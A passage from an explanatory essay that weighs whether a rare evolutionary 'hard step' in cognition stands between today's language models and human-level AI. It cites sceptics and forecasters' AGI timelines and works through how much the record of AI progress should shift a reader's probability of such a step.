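Others think something essential is still missing. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy reported that Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed claims that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (September 2026). Many forecasters also expect a long wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported a median date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among people with strong forecasting records, assuming AGI arrives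 before 2100. The institute's definition of AGI is demanding, requiring an AI to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

A design that AI lacks is a hard step only if it took extraordinary luck to evolve. If the missing ability is one that crows, octopuses and rats all have, such as a working grasp of physical objects, then it probably evolved without much difficulty after their last common ancestor, and engineers may only need a different training method. LeCun could therefore be right about language models even if there was no cognitive hard step. The case for a hard step would be stronger if the missing ability were unique to humans, but the time since humans and chimpanzees split is short for one to have occurred.

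How far the record should change someone's mind depends on what they would have expected to see if a hidden cognitive design step stood in the way of engineers. Someone who began with a 30 per cent probability of such a step, and thinks progress like today's is three times as likely without one, should lower that probability to 12.5 per cent. Someone who thinks language models would have come this far in either case, and would get stuck only later if the step exists, should stay at 30 per cent. They should lower the figure as AI takes on more of the tasks that seemed to need the missing design, and raise it if systems of very different kinds level off at the same point while their computing power keeps growing.
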